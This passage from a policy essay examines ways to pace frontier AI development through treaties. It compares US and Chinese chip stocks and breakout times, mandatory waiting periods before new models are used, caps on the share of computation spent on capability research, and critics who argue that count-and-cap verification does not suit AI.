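A treaty would also have to account for countries' different starting positions. *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (Parrack, 2026) puts American AI computation at about nine times China's, compared with ChinaTalk's figure of sixteen. If the United States starts the schedule with 1,000,000 chips and China with 111,000, cutting both by 90% leaves them with 100,000 and about 11,000. Without undeclared chips or better methods, the American breakout time would then be 116 days and the Chinese one almost three years.

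China would hardly accept that as equal security. But equal breakout times would mean equal stocks. Parrack argues that the United States can slow its research without losing its real advantage, because it leads by several years in computation and only a few months in research. A treaty based on equal breakout times would require it to give up its lead in computation.

Undeclared chips would also shorten China's breakout time far more than America's. If each country hid 50,000, the American breakout time would fall by a third, from 116 days to 77, while the Chinese one would fall from nearly three years to about six months. But hiding that many would be harder for China, because 50,000 chips is almost half its original declared stock.

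### Limits that count days

A rule can also leave the stock alone and make developers wait. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AI above a given level of capability is developed, in one country or worldwide. The best-known proposal of this kind comes from Dario Amodei, whose *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues that developers must slow down enough to proceed safely.

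The essay outlines an American law with five elements, including risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, and a waiting period before a company may use a new frontier model to improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* gives the wait as 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen. Anthropic has begun with a wait of 14 days. According to the Japanese news site Mynavi News, the period starts when training ends, and the company may still use the model for security and safety research if it has judged the model safe for internal use.

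A wait for a new model delays progress by less than the length of the wait, because research continues with the previous model. Suppose the new model makes research 20 percent faster. In 60 days with the old model, researchers do as much as they would have done in 50 days with the new one, so a 60-day wait delays progress by ten days. This delay recurs with every new generation and is longer when each generation is a bigger improvement.

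*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimate the total effect.

| Length of wait | Delay until AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay until superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
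| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. Lifland stresses that his figures are the middle of very wide ranges. He also generously assumed that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. Even so, Gould and Bostock point out that the result falls well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic also postponed the main training phase of its next model by at least six weeks. In Lifland's model, this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because the company's other research continued, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low.

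A waiting period set in days is easy to write into law and lengthen in steps. It also doesn't require an agreed inventory or the destruction of valuable equipment. But somebody has to decide when training has finished and whether a model is different enough to start a new wait. The wait is also hard to observe. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its postponed training run, and that the company itself draws the line between capability research and the exempt safety work. Evaluators with employee-like access could check both, which is one reason Amodei's proposals belong together. Placing such evaluators in a rival country's laboratories would be much harder.

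A waiting period slows a process but achieves little as arms reduction. The company keeps its chips, its staff and the new model, and it can end the wait by changing its mind, so the breakout time is zero.

Delaying a model's public release has a different effect from delaying its internal use. ChinaTalk argues that if American companies held back each model for six more months, Chinese developers would also have to wait six more months to learn from it, so the gap between the countries might hardly change. But the companies could keep using the unreleased models for their own research, so a release delay alone does not slow the growth of capability.

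### Thresholds or shares of computation

The fifth element of Amodei's outline would let an agency block the training or use of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Amodei prefers this to limits on computation. It resembles the tiered capability limits that OpenAI's leaders favour and, like them, depends on good tests. thezvi doubts that auditors can make such tests effective, and worries that a reluctant company could easily game the accompanying risk reports.

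Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project disagree with Amodei and would rather limit computation. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies regularly disclose how they divide their computation and that an independent auditor check the figures. In their example, a company uses 64 percent of its computation for research to make AI more capable, 19 percent for serving customers and 4 percent for other research, such as safety. A cap on the first category would move computation to the others. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent a disaster and would use it to arrange something more durable.

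A company could reduce the share of its computation spent on capability research in steps, from 64 percent to 40 and then to 15, without scrapping any chips. But limiting the share does not limit the total. If total computation stayed the same, going from 64 to 15 percent would cut capability research to a little under a quarter of its original amount. If the company's stock of chips instead grew 3.3-fold a year, as the world's stock of AI chips has, the research would return to its original amount after about 15 months. A reduction would therefore need a cap on the amount as well as the share. The auditor would also have to decide what counts as capability research, a distinction that Tech Trenches treats as unreliable.

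The Institute for Progress takes a more conditional approach, which would first specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If companies crossed a threshold, the government would give them incentives to move chips and staff from that research to spreading the benefits of existing AI or making further automation safer. Fist, Khan and colleagues set out preparations for this in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, though they are not certain the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides. They accept only measures that would have few downsides, or bring clear benefits, even if fully automated AI research never arrived. The measures should also not disadvantage more cautious companies and countries.

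Their most relevant recommendation for an eventual treaty is to develop verification technology now, so that governments that distrust each other could later reach an agreement. This technology could make the later rounds of a reduction feasible without committing anyone to the first. The proposal itself is not a reduction, because nothing happens until research crosses a threshold, and companies would then keep the same amount of computation but use it differently.

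### Does counting suit a general-purpose technology?

Some critics think that the whole approach is mistaken. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published in July by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, call it a category error to apply "count-and-cap verification logic" to AI. In their view AI is a general-purpose capability, and states compete over the industrial inputs behind it, such as computing power, chip factories, talent and energy. The same model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, and an inspector who checks the inventory will see no change. They conclude that chip time, weights, talent and electricity are unsuited to inspections or ceilings. (They disclose that Claude largely wrote the section of the article that contains this argument.)

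Dodge and Hochberg also object on political grounds. They expect that American companies would obey a treaty because courts would enforce it, while the Chinese government would help its own companies evade it. Even detecting violations may not help, since governments knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and did nothing effective about it. Dodge and Hochberg would have the United States and its allies deny China the inputs without negotiating.

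Inspectors cannot tell from a count of chips or models whether an AI is writing a legal brief or phishing emails, so counting is a poor way to prevent particular uses of existing AI. This objection applies only to some treaties. Under a ceiling on new training runs, inspectors have to establish whether a cluster is training a large model, which is difficult, but they do not have to know how the model will later be used.

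The claim that nobody can inspect the inputs also conflicts with Dodge and Hochberg's recommendation of strict controls on hardware, cloud access and even the chips already in circulation. To enforce those controls, officials have to know how many chips there are, who has them and who is renting them. Dodge and Hochberg concede that current enforcement is leaky, citing a case in which Singapore charged three men over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips and went to a different destination from the one declared. Better counting would help both an export control regime and a treaty.

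Verifying a treaty is harder than enforcing export controls, however, because an inspector has to count chips in a rival's territory with the rival's permission, while an exporting government controls its own border and can punish its own companies. Because AI is general-purpose, a cut would also affect civilians. Retiring warheads takes nothing from them, but the chips in the invented schedule would otherwise be serving customers and doing research, so each side would have a constant economic reason to hide some.

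A one-sided violation would matter more as the cuts went deeper. Suppose that China hides 50,000 chips throughout the schedule and the United States hides none. The American advantage, nominally nine to one, is then about six to one at the start. It falls to just under five after the first round, about three after the second and 1.6 after the third. An American government that expected China to cheat on this scale could still accept the first round and keep a large lead. Before accepting the third, it would need a much more accurate count or much more confidence that China would comply.
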